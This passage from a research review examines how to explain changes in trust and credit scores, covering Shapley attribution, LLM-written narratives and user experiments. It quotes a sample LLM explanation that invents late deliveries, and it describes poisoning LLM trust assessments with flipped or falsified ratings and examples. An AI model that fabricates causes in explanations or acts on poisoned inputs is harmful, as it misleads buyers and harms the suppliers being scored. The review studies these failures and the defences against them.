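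Budhathoki and colleagues prove that their method satisfies two axioms. The dummy axiom requires any cause that did not change to receive zero, so punctuality and identity receive zero here. The completeness axiom requires the effects to add up to the whole change, as −8 and −5 do. Subtracting old contributions from new ones satisfies completeness but breaks the dummy axiom, which is why that method attributed part of the change to the supplier's unchanged punctuality.

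For models that are not weighted sums, the method can treat every input as a separate cause alongside the model. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so although the exact calculation finishes within minutes for up to 30 inputs, Budhathoki and colleagues average over a random sample of combinations when there are more. The exact calculation gives a company exact answers if it runs its own models. An outsider has to estimate the models from past scores, which introduces errors, and in simulations these errors varied much more when the true model was nonlinear.

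They also tried the method on the earnings of 595 American heads of household in 1976 and 1982, using a regression instead of a scoring model. About 76% of the average rise came from a change in how the regression related earnings to personal characteristics, and 24% came from changes in the characteristics themselves, chiefly six more years of work experience. Education received zero because nobody's education had changed. But for the person whose earnings rose most, changes in characteristics were the larger cause, since he or she had gained experience and worked 50 weeks a year instead of 40. A company that revises its model should therefore calculate the split for each supplier rather than send them all the average explanation. The earnings data had no known right answer, so the exercise shows only that the results are plausible.

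### What the split leaves open

The supplier was suspended because of both changes together, although the figures of −8 and −5 make its record look like the main cause. The company suspends any supplier that scores below 80, and this one would have scored 83 with the new facts alone and 86 with the new model alone. Telling the buyer that "the supplier got worse" would be true but misleading, because the same record would have passed under the old model.

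It may be clearer to say that the new facts alone would have lowered the score by 6 points and the new model alone by 3, and that the other 4 points come from the combination, because the disputes rating fell at the same time as its weight rose. The Shapley value divides those 4 points equally, which is only a convention. Budhathoki and colleagues accept that if the changes have a natural order, it can replace averaging over all orders. If the company installed the new model on 1 June and the disputes arrived on 10 June, it could report that the model lowered the score by 3 points and the disputes then lowered it by 10.

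The split also doesn't show whether the new model is better than the old one. If the company gave disputes more weight because they had predicted failed deliveries in the past, 76 may be more accurate than the earlier 89. If nobody can say why the weights changed, the buyer has reason to discount the part of the drop caused by the new model.

The method can trace a change in a score to the algorithm's inputs, but it cannot show why those inputs changed. A lower disputes rating could result from shoddy goods, a port strike, or a single customer who complains about everything. A change attributed to "new facts" may even come from old facts expiring. If an Amazon seller loses points because old orders have expired, it would be wrong to describe that as a rise in policy breaches.

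Changes can also cancel out. If new facts had added 8 points while a new model removed 8, the score would have stayed at 89 and the buyer would have received no alert. Budhathoki and colleagues give a contrived case in which the formulas assign zero effect to each of two causes, although both changed. An input goes from +1 to −1, while the model switches from returning the input to returning its negative, so the output is 1 both times.

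Finally, somebody must have kept both versions of the model and both sets of inputs. Anyone could do the calculation for an HCS-25 score, because its inputs and weights are public, but perhaps only the issuer could do it for an AGTP-TRUST score. Even the issuer could not do it if the new model used an input that nobody had recorded at the earlier date.

### How the comparison changes the reason

An explanation of a fall in the score compares the supplier with its own past, but the company has to choose a starting date. If the supplier scored 76 a year ago, 89 in the spring and 76 now, it has lost 13 points since the spring and none since last year. An explanation of the score's level usually compares the supplier with someone else, and the choice of comparison then matters even more.

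Lenders have studied this problem because US rules entitle refused applicants to reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare a refused applicant with a reference point that the bank would have approved, and use the Shapley rule to divide the difference in estimated risk among the inputs. The reference point could be an applicant with very high values on every input, an applicant with median values, the nearest point the bank would approve, or the nearest such point the applicant could reach by changing only some of the inputs. The method works with any of these and has no preferred one.

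The nearest approvable point shows a scored party what to change, which may not be what caused the problem. The supplier would reach 80 if its disputes rating rose from 60 to 68. It would also reach 80 by raising its punctuality rating from 90 to 100, even if it resolved no disputes.

Two other suppliers, both with a passing score of 82 under the new model, show how the choice of reference affects the reason:

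| Ratings of the comparison supplier | Effect of punctuality | Effect of disputes | Effect of identity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 84 and 80 | +4 | −12 | +2 | −6 |
| 100, 64 and 100 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |

The leading reason is disputes in the top row and punctuality in the bottom row. Both rows add up correctly, so the buyer cannot use completeness to decide which comparison to use.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained a sample of the refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's decision trees. Switching from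 random to similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of those refused. Keeping the same 50 but replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered more than errors in the model.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The model scored this applicant's risk about 1.75 higher, in log-odds of default, than that of either comparison group, one random and one similar to the applicant. Against the random group, late payments contributed 1.87, more than the whole gap, because other factors partly offset them. Use of credit contributed almost nothing, since that group also used 53% on average. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, so the contribution of late payments fell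 to 0.61. That group used only 27% of its credit, so use of credit became the leading reason, contributing 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

The same applicant's 24-year credit history counted against them in the random comparison, because the simulated risk formula assigns lower risk to heavy borrowers with newer credit files. Nair and colleagues would prevent such results by constraining the model, for example so that a longer credit history can only lower the estimated risk. They argue that a lender cannot give reasonable explanations for decisions from a model that breaks such basic expectations.

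Another problem is that overlapping inputs can hide the main reason for a score by splitting its contribution between them. In an example from Nair and colleagues, an applicant had an estimated 86% chance of default. Three related measures of overdue debt contributed 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap from the reference point, and the short credit history contributed 26%, so no reason stood out. When they treated the three measures as one, overdue debt contributed 76% and was clearly the main reason. Grouping also avoids calculations on impossible applicants, such as someone with overdue accounts but no overdue amount.

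The main reason for a score is not always the most informative fact about the risk. Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much each group of facts changes the odds of default once everything else in the file is known. Use of credit contributed 0.42 on average to the gap in refused applicants' scores but added only 0.19 once the rest of the file was known, because late payments and other facts already revealed much of the same financial stress. Likewise, a buyer who has already accounted for a supplier's late deliveries should give less weight to disputes about them.

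SHAP, the most widely used method for explaining single predictions, applies the Shapley rule to the difference between one prediction and the average over a background sample of cases. As the population changes, the company has to decide whether to update that sample. If the average disputes rating in it rose from 60 to 75, the contribution of this supplier's rating of 60 would go from 0 to −7.5, even though neither the supplier nor the model had changed. If the company kept the old sample, it would be comparing the supplier with a population that no longer existed. Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, found that updating the background sample as the data changed made explanations more stable over time in lending records from 2015 to 2024. An explanation of a score change should therefore name the dates and any comparison group it uses.

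### Checking a new version of a model

A company that replaces its model may want to know how the new version treats all its suppliers before their scores change. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) proposes calculating each input's attribution for the same record under the old and new versions, then subtracting one from the other. Each attribution is calculated by replacing one input with a typical value and measuring how far the output moves.

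If a typical supplier has 80 for everything, this supplier's new ratings of 90, 60 and 100 get attributions of +5, −6 and +4 under the old model and +4, −10 and +2 under the new one. The differences are −1, −4 and −2, which add up to −7, the drop from 83 to 76 that the new model causes on these ratings. More than half of the drop comes from the new model's harsher treatment of disputes.

The differences do not always add up to the change in the score. If the typical ratings are 80, 70 and 90, the differences are −1, −2 and −1, which add up to −4, but the score fell by 7. The other 3 points are missing because the typical supplier's own score also fell by 3. Hemmat and Fatemi call the average size of this mismatch the delta conservation error. A large error is a sign that the list of differences does not account for what happened to the scores.

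Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 updates, covering five kinds of model and three small datasets about tumours, wines and handwritten digits. The average error was 0.53 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of its inputs. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, it was 29.6, while the attributions had changed by 36.2 in total. In such models the effect of one input depends on the others, so changing them one at a time describes their combined effect poorly. When the error is large, Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to a method whose attributions add up.

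The paper also suggests thresholds for deciding whether an update is harmless or needs a person to investigate it, but warns that these are not universal. The tests included no trust or credit scores. Because the method keeps the record fixed, it can audit a new version but cannot explain a fall like this supplier's, where the facts changed too.

### Filling in a template

An attribution does not always determine how to word the explanation. In the refused applicant's case, Sudjianto and Burakov had grouped the credit limit, the balance and the share of credit in use. If that group makes a large contribution, the person writing the letter cannot tell from it whether to mention a high balance or a low limit.

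The safest way to produce text is to fill in the blanks of a fixed sentence. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) presents such templates for explaining why one provider has a better reputation score than another, along with a procedure for choosing which factors to mention. It also reports a test of the sentences on 30 people.

In one example, provider B scores 0.64 and provider D scores 0.58. After weighting, B is ahead by 0.12 on quality and 0.06 on cost, while D is ahead by 0.11 on timeliness. The procedure finds the smallest set of B's advantages that outweighs all of D's advantages. Quality alone is enough, so the sentence gives only quality as the main reason for B's better reputation. This is short and accurate, but a buyer who needs parts quickly would want to know that D is much more punctual.

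Other templates cover facts that can't be seen from a score. One is for a provider that has lower ratings on average but higher recent ones. Another is for cases where the user has had few dealings with either provider, so the comparison relies on other people's reports.

A company could adapt these templates to a score change by treating the same supplier in March and in June as if it were two providers. But the templates assume that one formula produced both scores, so the company would have to write another sentence for changes to the model. Using templates prevents the explanation from including a late delivery that never happened, but the company would need to foresee every kind of cause, because a port strike would go unmentioned unless a template covered it.

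### Letting a language model write the explanation

A language model can turn an explanation into free-form prose. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) presents XAIStories, in which GPT-4 receives a scoring model's input and output along with an existing explanation, and writes a narrative from them. The explanation can be a set of SHAP values or a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have altered the result. The narrative can then be based on this explanation rather than on GPT-4's guess about how the scoring model works.

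*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added a way to grade the text. Its Narrator receives a list of inputs with their values and SHAP contributions. It can write, for example, that the size of a house adds about $16,400 to its predicted price when the list gives a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07. A separate Grader compares the text with the list. Both used GPT-4o.

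The Grader gives 1 for accuracy if every stated value and direction is right, and 0 otherwise. Omissions do not affect this grade, but they lower a separate grade for completeness, which runs from 0 to 2. In a test on 50 narratives that people had already labelled, the Grader's accuracy grade matched the human label for 48. It marked one of the 16 inaccurate narratives as accurate.

Zytek and colleagues also found that matching a desired style can make the text less accurate. Without any sample texts to imitate, the Narrator averaged 4 out of 4 for accuracy on a rescaled grade and 2.5 for fluency, meaning how well the text matches the desired style. With five handwritten samples, fluency rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.1. With one handwritten sample and three that the system had generated and checked, fluency was 3.7 and accuracy was 3.8.

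Some of the lost accuracy probably came from the Grader's mistakes. It gave one set of narratives about computer files zero for accuracy, apparently because they called a file "larger" and the Grader had no information about the usual size. It also marked a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom wrong. Similarly, neither the writer nor the checker of a supplier score's explanation can verify a phrase such as "unusually many disputes" without knowing how many disputes are usual.

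Zytek and colleagues suggest using the Grader as a safeguard, with readers shown the original chart whenever the text scores too low. They add that high-risk uses would need a more accurate grader than theirs. Newer language models may well make fewer mistakes, but a company would still need to measure how often its own narratives are wrong.

### Two explanations of the supplier's fall

A language model that received only the two scores and a list of recent disputes might write this:

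> The supplier's score has fallen from 89 to 76 because its performance has worsened. Disputes are increasing, so it seems to be struggling to meet customers' expectations, and late deliveries are a further concern. We recommend suspending it until it becomes more reliable.

The text reads well, but the punctuality rating never changed, so the late deliveries are made up. It also leaves out the new model, without which the score would have been 83. Nothing in the file shows that the supplier is struggling, and the phrase "until its reliability improves" gives neither the buyer nor the supplier anything to act on.

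A better explanation is less smooth:

> The supplier's score fell from 89 to 76 between March and June, below the suspension limit of 80. Its rating for freedom from disputes dropped from 80 to 60. In the same period, we introduced a new scoring model that gives disputes more weight. The lower rating accounts for about 8 points of the fall and the new model for about 5. Either change alone would have left the score above 80. Punctuality and verified identity have not changed. We do not know who was at fault in the new disputes. If the supplier is cleared and its disputes rating returns to 80, its score will be 86. A disputes rating of 68 would be enough to bring the score to 80.

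With this version, the buyer knows to look next into who was at fault in the disputes, and can ask the people who run the scoring system why they changed the weights. The buyer can also see from the figure of 86 in the text that the supplier would not get back to 89 even if it were cleared of everything. To score 89 under the new model, the supplier would need a disputes rating of 86, which is higher than its rating in March.

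The better explanation makes no recommendation. It gives the buyer the evidence for a decision that the company has asked the buyer to make.

### Checking fluent text against the attribution

A fluent, plausible text can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not state what actually produced the score. The invented late deliveries are plausible because unreliable suppliers often deliver late. A buyer who knows the trade may find them more convincing than the true cause, so the company has to check the text against the numbers rather than judge it by how it reads.

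*How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the claims from a narrative so that a program can compare them with the SHAP table. He and Martens (2026) use this method in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* to correct the text automatically. For each input, their system extracts its importance rank, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value if given. An ordinary program then looks for mismatches, and the narrator rewrites the text.

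In one of their examples, a narrative about a student's predicted results gave 5 instead of 4 for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the importance of going out and past failures. A reader could not have spotted these errors from the prose alone. He and Martens tested several versions of the system with five language models on five datasets. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds of correction.

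This kind of check would catch the invented late deliveries, because the attribution for a change in punctuality is zero. It would miss the omitted model change if it relied on an ordinary SHAP table, which has no row for a new version of the model. The company needs to list the new version as a separate cause and reject any text that omits a cause above a certain size. It should also require the text to give figures, because a comparison of values can't find errors in text that contains none.

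Claims such as "struggling to meet customers' expectations" are harder to check because the table contains nothing to compare them with. *How good is my story?* explores perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a piece of text, as a test for such additions. He and Martens report that perplexity was ineffective when the additions were part of a full paragraph. Even if it worked there, it would be of limited use, because a commonplace falsehood is not surprising. It is safer to delete any statement about causes outside the scoring system unless the file contains a source for it.

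Statements about what would reverse the fall are the easiest to test. The company can enter a disputes rating of 68 into the new model and see whether the result is 80.

None of these checks tests whether the attribution itself is correct. If the attribution misdescribes the model, a narrative can agree with every number in the table and still be wrong about the score. The mismatches in Delta-Audit suggest that attributions can misdescribe random forests.

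Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. The prompts included typical values among accepted applicants, so a model had the information to write that a 48-month loan was much longer than the average of about 18 months. Certain input values still led the models to make plausible but false statements. Where those values were more common in one social group, that group received less faithful explanations.

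When Van den Bulck and colleagues told the language models an applicant's sex, age, race or similar characteristics, the models also gave less explanation or used a more negative tone for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes. Withholding these characteristics mostly removed that problem but did not correct the false statements, which required a more faithful language model. A company that explains scores to suppliers in many countries could run a similar test by changing only the country in a supplier's file and comparing the explanations.

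## Experiments in which people were given explained trust scores

The better of the two explanations gives the reason the supplier's score fell from 89 to 76, but only an experiment can show whether buyers who read it make better decisions. In a direct test, professional reviewers would decide real, high-stakes cases. Researchers would tell some of them why each score had changed, then compare the reviewers' decisions with what the scored parties went on to do. None of the closest experiments measures high-stakes decisions about a changed score, and most used students or volunteers, who lost nothing by being wrong.

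### Arguments in place of reputation scores

Nunes and colleagues tested their sentence templates on 30 computer science students in Brazil, 29 of them men. Each student first rated 15 simulated deliveries, which the system used to calculate reputations. In each of the ten rounds that followed, the student saw three delivery firms ranked by reputation, along with either a table of scores or a few sentences of argument, and said on a seven-point scale whether they would have ranked the firms the same way. The student then saw the true facts about each firm, such as its price, average delivery time and chance of losing a parcel, and answered the question again.

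If the two answers are close, the table or the arguments had given the student a good idea of what the firms were like. The rankings came from two reputation formulas, FIRE and TRAVOS, and the average gaps were similar for all four combinations:

| Formula | Gap after reading arguments | Gap after reading scores |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| TRAVOS | 1.80 | 1.97 |

Nunes and colleagues found no significant difference between these figures and concluded that the details missing from the arguments do not help people judge providers. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 30 people can easily miss a real difference. The analysis also treats the 300 answers as independent, although each student gave ten of them. With four groups, the printed chi-squared value of 13.7 would give a p-value of about 0.003, not the printed 0.94. The averages are so close that the 13.7 is probably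 the misprint.

Students rejected about 40% of the rankings once they knew the facts. These rankings are more informative because they show whether people notice when a score is wrong for them. Students had usually accepted them at first. The exception was students shown TRAVOS arguments, who had already disagreed in 35% of these cases. Their answers moved by 2.47 points on average when they learned the facts, compared with 3.42 for students shown TRAVOS scores. With FIRE, the arguments did slightly worse than the scores.

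Nunes and colleagues suggest a reason for this. FIRE combines a student's own experience with other people's ratings using weights the student chose, so the student learns nothing new from an argument about those weights. TRAVOS calculates how much weight to give other people's ratings without asking the student. Students can therefore learn from its arguments that a firm came first because strangers rated it highly, and those who don't care what strangers think have grounds to object.

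They did not test this idea, and the follow-up comparisons they report include no significant difference between TRAVOS arguments and TRAVOS scores for the rejected rankings. But if they are right, the most useful sentence in the supplier's explanation may be the one about the new scoring model, because it tells the buyer that somebody made a choice, which the buyer may think was a mistake.

The students preferred the tables of scores to the written arguments. They rated the tables 6.17 out of 7 for making the ranking understandable and the arguments 4.83, and the gap was wider for trustworthiness (5.73 and 3.70). Five students said that text, unlike scores, could persuade them, although scores had also led students to accept rankings they later rejected. Another student liked the text because small differences in a table are hard to interpret, and asked, "How much is 0.002 of reliability?"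 Longer explanations did not measurably affect the gap or the time students took.

Nunes and colleagues expect real systems to show scores and arguments together, but their experiment always showed one without the other. The students judged whether a ranking suited their own preferences, which is easier than judging whether a supplier is acting in bad faith. Nobody had to explain a change over time, because the arguments compared different firms, whereas the buyer needs to compare one firm with its own past.

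### Reasoning written by a language model

Wang and colleagues gave 20 volunteers questions that had right and wrong answers. The questions came from Advogato, an online community whose members rate each other's skill as programmers on four levels. Each question showed part of this network of ratings and asked how much one member trusted another. The volunteers came from the researchers' own institution and knew basic mathematics but had no background in the subject.

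Each volunteer answered the same 12 questions with and without step-by-step reasoning from a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick). Wang and colleagues removed the model's final answer so that volunteers would have to read the reasoning. With the reasoning, volunteers' accuracy rose by 28.97% and their self-rated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 24.73%.

The 28.97% gain in accuracy is probably relative. The volunteers gave 240 answers in each condition, and a gain of 28.97 percentage points would be 69.5 answers, which is not a whole number. If every answer counted equally, only two pairs of totals give a relative rise of 28.97%, which are 107 correct answers rising to 138 and 145 rising to 187. Accuracy would then have risen from 44.6% to 57.5%, or from 60.4% to 77.9%. Either is a sizeable improvement, but of about 13 or 17.5 percentage points rather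 than 29.

Part of the improvement may come from practice. Every question appeared twice, and Wang and colleagues do not say in what order. If the version with reasoning tended to come second, some volunteers would have done better on it without any help, because they had already worked through the problem once.

A more serious gap is that the results do not separate good reasoning from bad. On 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of Advogato members, each of the three models was right about 67% of the time. If the 12 questions were typical, about four of them came with reasoning that led to a wrong answer. A volunteer who got six questions right unaided and then always followed the reasoning would get eight right, an increase of a third, while accepting all the model's mistakes. The reported gain is therefore compatible with complete overreliance, and the rise in confidence could include more confidence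 in wrong answers.

It is also unclear whether people and models did better together than the models did alone. The volunteers did worse than the models' usual 67% if they scored 57.5%, but better if they scored 77.9%. The experiment had no condition in which people saw the model's answer without its reasoning, so it cannot show how much the explanation added to the advice.

### How accurate the language models were

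A clear explanation of an inaccurate score can do harm, so it matters how well these language models assess trust. Wang and colleagues compared them with neural networks trained on 80% of the labelled data in each collection. The language models received only three solved examples per question. On Advogato, the best language model scored 0.673 and the best neural network 0.744. The gap was smaller for a network of people who vouch for each other's encryption keys (0.850 and 0.872), and both scored 0.881 on the review site Epinions.

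When the trained networks also had just three examples, they did much worse, with a best score of 0.518 on Advogato. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well on Advogato as a network trained on 1,500 labels. A language model could therefore help a new marketplace that has little history. Two Bitcoin trading platforms in the study collected only 195 and 292 ratings in their first 90 days, too few to train a network reliably. Wang and colleagues propose using a language model in this early period and a trained network later.

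The results for the smaller platform, Bitcoin-Alpha, need checking. The main table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.532, but the statistical appendix gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.611 to 0.675 for its average score. These figures cannot both come from the same runs. All three models compared are also well behind current models, which may be more accurate.

Some of the models' apparent understanding came from the instructions. In a set of artificial puzzles, one rule was that trust passed along a chain of people is as strong as the weakest link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the expected answer 5% of the time without instructions about this rule and every time with them. A designer could reasonably choose a different rule, such as letting trust fade with each step. A model can apply the rule correctly and still give a buyer an answer that depends on an assumption the buyer would reject,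 so the explanation should state the rule.

Explanations also take time to produce. A language model took several seconds to assess each pair of people, while most of the trained networks could assess thousands of pairs in under a second. Wang and colleagues sped up the language models by putting many pairs into one query, but with large batches the models often left out the step-by-step reasoning. A company would have to use the slower method to get an explanation for every score, or it could request reasoning only for the cases that go to a reviewer.

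### Sound reasoning from false ratings

Manipulated data easily misled the language models. On Bitcoin-Alpha, Wang and colleagues switched 30% of the ratings surrounding each pair of users from trust to distrust or the reverse. DeepSeek-V3's score, on a measure that gives trusted and distrusted users equal weight, fell by 10.8 percentage points. When they also gave the false ratings recent dates, the score fell by 22.3 points, because the models give the most weight to recent behaviour. Falsifying the answers in the three solved examples lowered the score most, by 35.7 points.

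A simple defence recovered up to 29 of these points. It removes sudden bursts of ratings just before the assessment, corrects solved examples whose answers contradict their data, and adds examples with deliberately altered ratings so that the model learns to handle such ratings.

Under the attack with recent dates, Llama 4 Maverick justified a low assessment by citing several recent ratings of zero. The ratings were in the model's input and the inference was reasonable, so neither a reviewer reading the explanation nor a program comparing it with the input would find anything wrong. If competitors had filed false complaints against the supplier, an explanation of its new score could be completely faithful and still lead the buyer to suspend a sound firm. To detect this, the buyer would have to find out who had complained and whether they had ever bought anything.

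### Professional fraud analysts

Fraud teams are much closer to the buyer's position than student volunteers are. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had professional analysts judge real online transactions using the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, or the data with both the score and an explanation of it. The explanations came from three standard methods, including SHAP, for dividing a score among its inputs.

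Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them less accurate, and explaining the score recovered only part of that loss. Explanations therefore helped compared with the score alone, but analysts were better off with only the data unless speed matters more than accuracy. The experiment by Wang and colleagues did not test the score without an explanation, so its results are hard to interpret.

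Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then ran a new version of the experiment, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, with the set-up changed to match how analysts would really use the system. They found no evidence that the same kinds of explanation added anything. They attributed the different conclusion to the earlier experiment's design, which had simplified the task in ways that did not reflect real use.

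The way an experiment counts mistakes can have this effect. If it counts them all equally, wrongly approving a $5,000 order scores the same as wrongly refusing a $20 one. An explanation that helps with many small orders would then look valuable, though it might be worth almost nothing to the shop. The same would apply to the buyer, who loses four times as much by keeping a bad supplier as by suspending a good one.

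The later result is the better guide to practice because it comes from the more realistic test, but it does not rule out that other explanations could help. The explanations in both experiments covered why a transaction had a certain score at one moment, mostly by listing the inputs that contributed to it. An analyst can often see those inputs in the transaction data anyway. An explanation of what changed since March might give a buyer information that is not in the current file.

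### A robot that explains its changing trust

Students at Delft University of Technology used a game to test explanations of changes in a trust score. The player and a robot called RescueBot had ten minutes to find six victims on a map and bring them to safety. Some tasks needed both of them, such as moving a large rock or carrying a badly injured victim.

The robot scored its trust in the player's competence and willingness separately for each of three kinds of task. Each score started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1. The player's actions raised or lowered scores by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the importance of the task. For example, lying about where a badly injured victim was lowered both competence and willingness by 0.4. If the robot's trust fell too low, it stopped relying on the player and did whatever it could alone.

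In Sahin's version, described in *Communicating Trust Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams* (2024), the robot sent a chat message when an action changed its trust. If the player claimed to have searched a room but the robot found a stone blocking the entrance, it reported the stone and said its trust in the player's searching had "significantly decreased". In Loghin's *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams* (2024), a written summary interrupted the game three times to list the player's actions, the percentage by which each had changed the robot's trust, and the robot's resulting decisions. Dumitrescu (2024), in a thesis on visual explanations given during play, showed players a live graph of the robot's trust. Pointing at a change in the graph displayed a short reason for it.

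Other players had the same robot without these explanations. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction on five-point scales:

| Explanation | People in the analysis | Trust without and with it | Satisfaction without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message at each change (Sahin) | 40 | 3.49 and 4.09 | 3.79 and 4.41 |
| Summary of changes (Loghin) | 56 | 3.56 and 4.25 | 3.79 and 4.57 |
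| Graph with reasons (Dumitrescu) | 44 | 3.51 and 4.26 | 3.69 and 4.34 |

All three students reported that the increases were statistically significant, but Sahin's result for trust is doubtful. Sahin reports a t-statistic of 3.54, while the standard deviations in the thesis (1.08 and 0.91, with 20 people in each group) imply one of about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The groups also differed in ways other than the explanation. In Loghin's experiment, 82% of the people who received summaries had studied computer science, compared with half of the others. Ten people played on slower Windows laptops, all of them in the group without summaries. This could explain why everyone with summaries rescued all the victims while the others completed 91% of the task on average. Among people who received summaries, answers to the eight questions about trust were also not very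 consistent with each other, perhaps because some misunderstood words such as "wary". Dumitrescu's experiment had the same problem with laptops. It started with 46 people, but Dumitrescu dropped one unusual result from the group given explanations and a randomly chosen one from the other group.

The agreement between the experiments is weaker support than it appears, because the theses by Sahin, Loghin and Dumitrescu probably shared many of the people who played without explanations. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) combined five versions of the explanation and a comparison group, with 120 people in all, yet the three theses report 142 participants in total for just three of those versions. The average ratings from people who played without explanations are also nearly identical in the three theses. If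 those people happened to give low ratings, every explanation would look better than it was.

The remaining two versions came from Marossi (2024), in *Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams using Visual Summaries*, and from Uleia (2024), in *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams*. In Uleia's study of 44 players, the live display showed how much the robot trusted the player but gave no reasons. It did not significantly increase trust in the robot. Uleia found that it improved satisfaction, whereas Centeio Jorge and colleagues report no improvement in trust or satisfaction. Both results suggest that showing people a changing score increases their trust less than explaining why it changed.

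### Why more trust does not mean better decisions

The players in these games were the ones being scored, like a supplier who is told why its score fell. Nobody played the buyer. The results may therefore help a company decide what to tell its suppliers, but they offer little evidence about what to show its reviewers.

The ratings need careful interpretation even as evidence about suppliers. Trust in a system is only desirable if the system deserves it, and none of these students compared a robot that judged players correctly with one that judged them wrongly. A convincing message from a badly designed robot might have raised trust just as much. The trust of Sahin's robot also depended on how unpleasant a task was, for example because it was far away or in a flooded area. Sahin left this out of the messages to keep them short, and players could not have known it was missing.

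Another problem with the satisfaction ratings is that the questionnaire is mainly about whether the explanations are detailed enough, complete and useful. People who had received more explanations were therefore likely to give higher ratings, whether or not the explanations improved their play.

Players' behavior changed less than what they said. Those who read Loghin's summaries followed the robot's recommendations 2.46 times on average, compared with 3.00 times for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Dumitrescu likewise found no significant difference in how often players joined in tasks that the robot proposed. In Sahin's experiment, the robot's final trust in the player averaged 0.82 with messages and 0.75 without, but this difference was not significant either. If the explanations had taught players to behave more reliably, the robot's final trust should have been clearly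 higher with messages, although there wasn't much room for improvement.

Some players did say they had used the information. One of Loghin's participants liked seeing each decrease in red, "so that I could correct it". Another wanted to perform better after learning that the robot did not trust them enough. An explanation that names the action responsible for a lower score could help a supplier for the same reason, if the supplier can correct the problem. It would be less useful to a supplier whose score fell because the company changed its weights.

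### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can misunderstand an accurate explanation by drawing conclusions it does not support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied this with real credit records, presented as applications for a higher credit card limit. A neural network with six inputs estimated each applicant's chance of approval and was right 73% of the time.

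In interviews, nine people looked at three kinds of explanation for individual applicants. One showed how much each input contributed to the result, another showed what would have to change for a different result, and the third was a curve of how the score would move if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. The explanations contained only some of the information that the interviewers asked for.

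People generally read correctly what the explanations showed, but when an explanation didn't contain the answer, they often invented one without realising it. Some used the shape of a curve to judge how important an input was, although the curve shows only what would happen if that input changed. Xuan and colleagues give a similar example involving a chart of each input's contribution to the score. Someone sees that an input lowered the score and concludes that the applicant should increase it, but the chart doesn't show whether increasing or decreasing it would help.

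Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details that people need to interpret them. Offering more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. People who believed they already had an answer did not always notice that the new information contradicted it.

The researchers then built a chatbot to address this misunderstanding. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot says so and explains why before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this approach significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for lists of contributions and for curves. The study measured how well people understood explanations but did not ask them to make credit decisions.

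The supplier's explanation could lead to the same kind of mistake. It attributes about 8 points of the fall to the lower disputes rating, so a buyer might expect the supplier to regain 8 points if that rating returned to 80. The supplier would actually regain 10, because disputes now have a weight of 0.5 and the rating would rise by 20. The explanation prevents this error by giving the resulting score, 86, but the buyer could still assume that disputes also caused another supplier's fall, or that the 8 points measure how badly the supplier behaved. The company could add a sentence to rule out each of these readings, but it would first have to ask its buyers what they had concluded from the text.

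## Experiments on whether written AI explanations improve decisions

A written explanation can lead a buyer to agree with a score more often without making the buyer better at noticing when the score is wrong. Most experiments on this used other kinds of AI advice, with participants predicting strangers' incomes, sorting reviews or judging whether a person had written a text. The results show how people respond to explained advice in general, but they are only indirect evidence about a buyer who reads why a supplier's score fell.

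### What an experiment should measure

Suppose a buyer decides whether to keep or suspend each of 100 suppliers, and the system's recommendation is right for 75 of them. The buyer might respond to an explanation like this:

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right (75 cases) | 60 | 63 |
| Followed when wrong (25 cases) | 15 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

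The buyer decides correctly by following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. With the explanation, the buyer follows the system six more times, which adds three correct decisions and three mistakes. Researchers would therefore find no effect if they measured only overall accuracy, but they might consider the explanation a success if they measured only how often the buyer agreed with the system.

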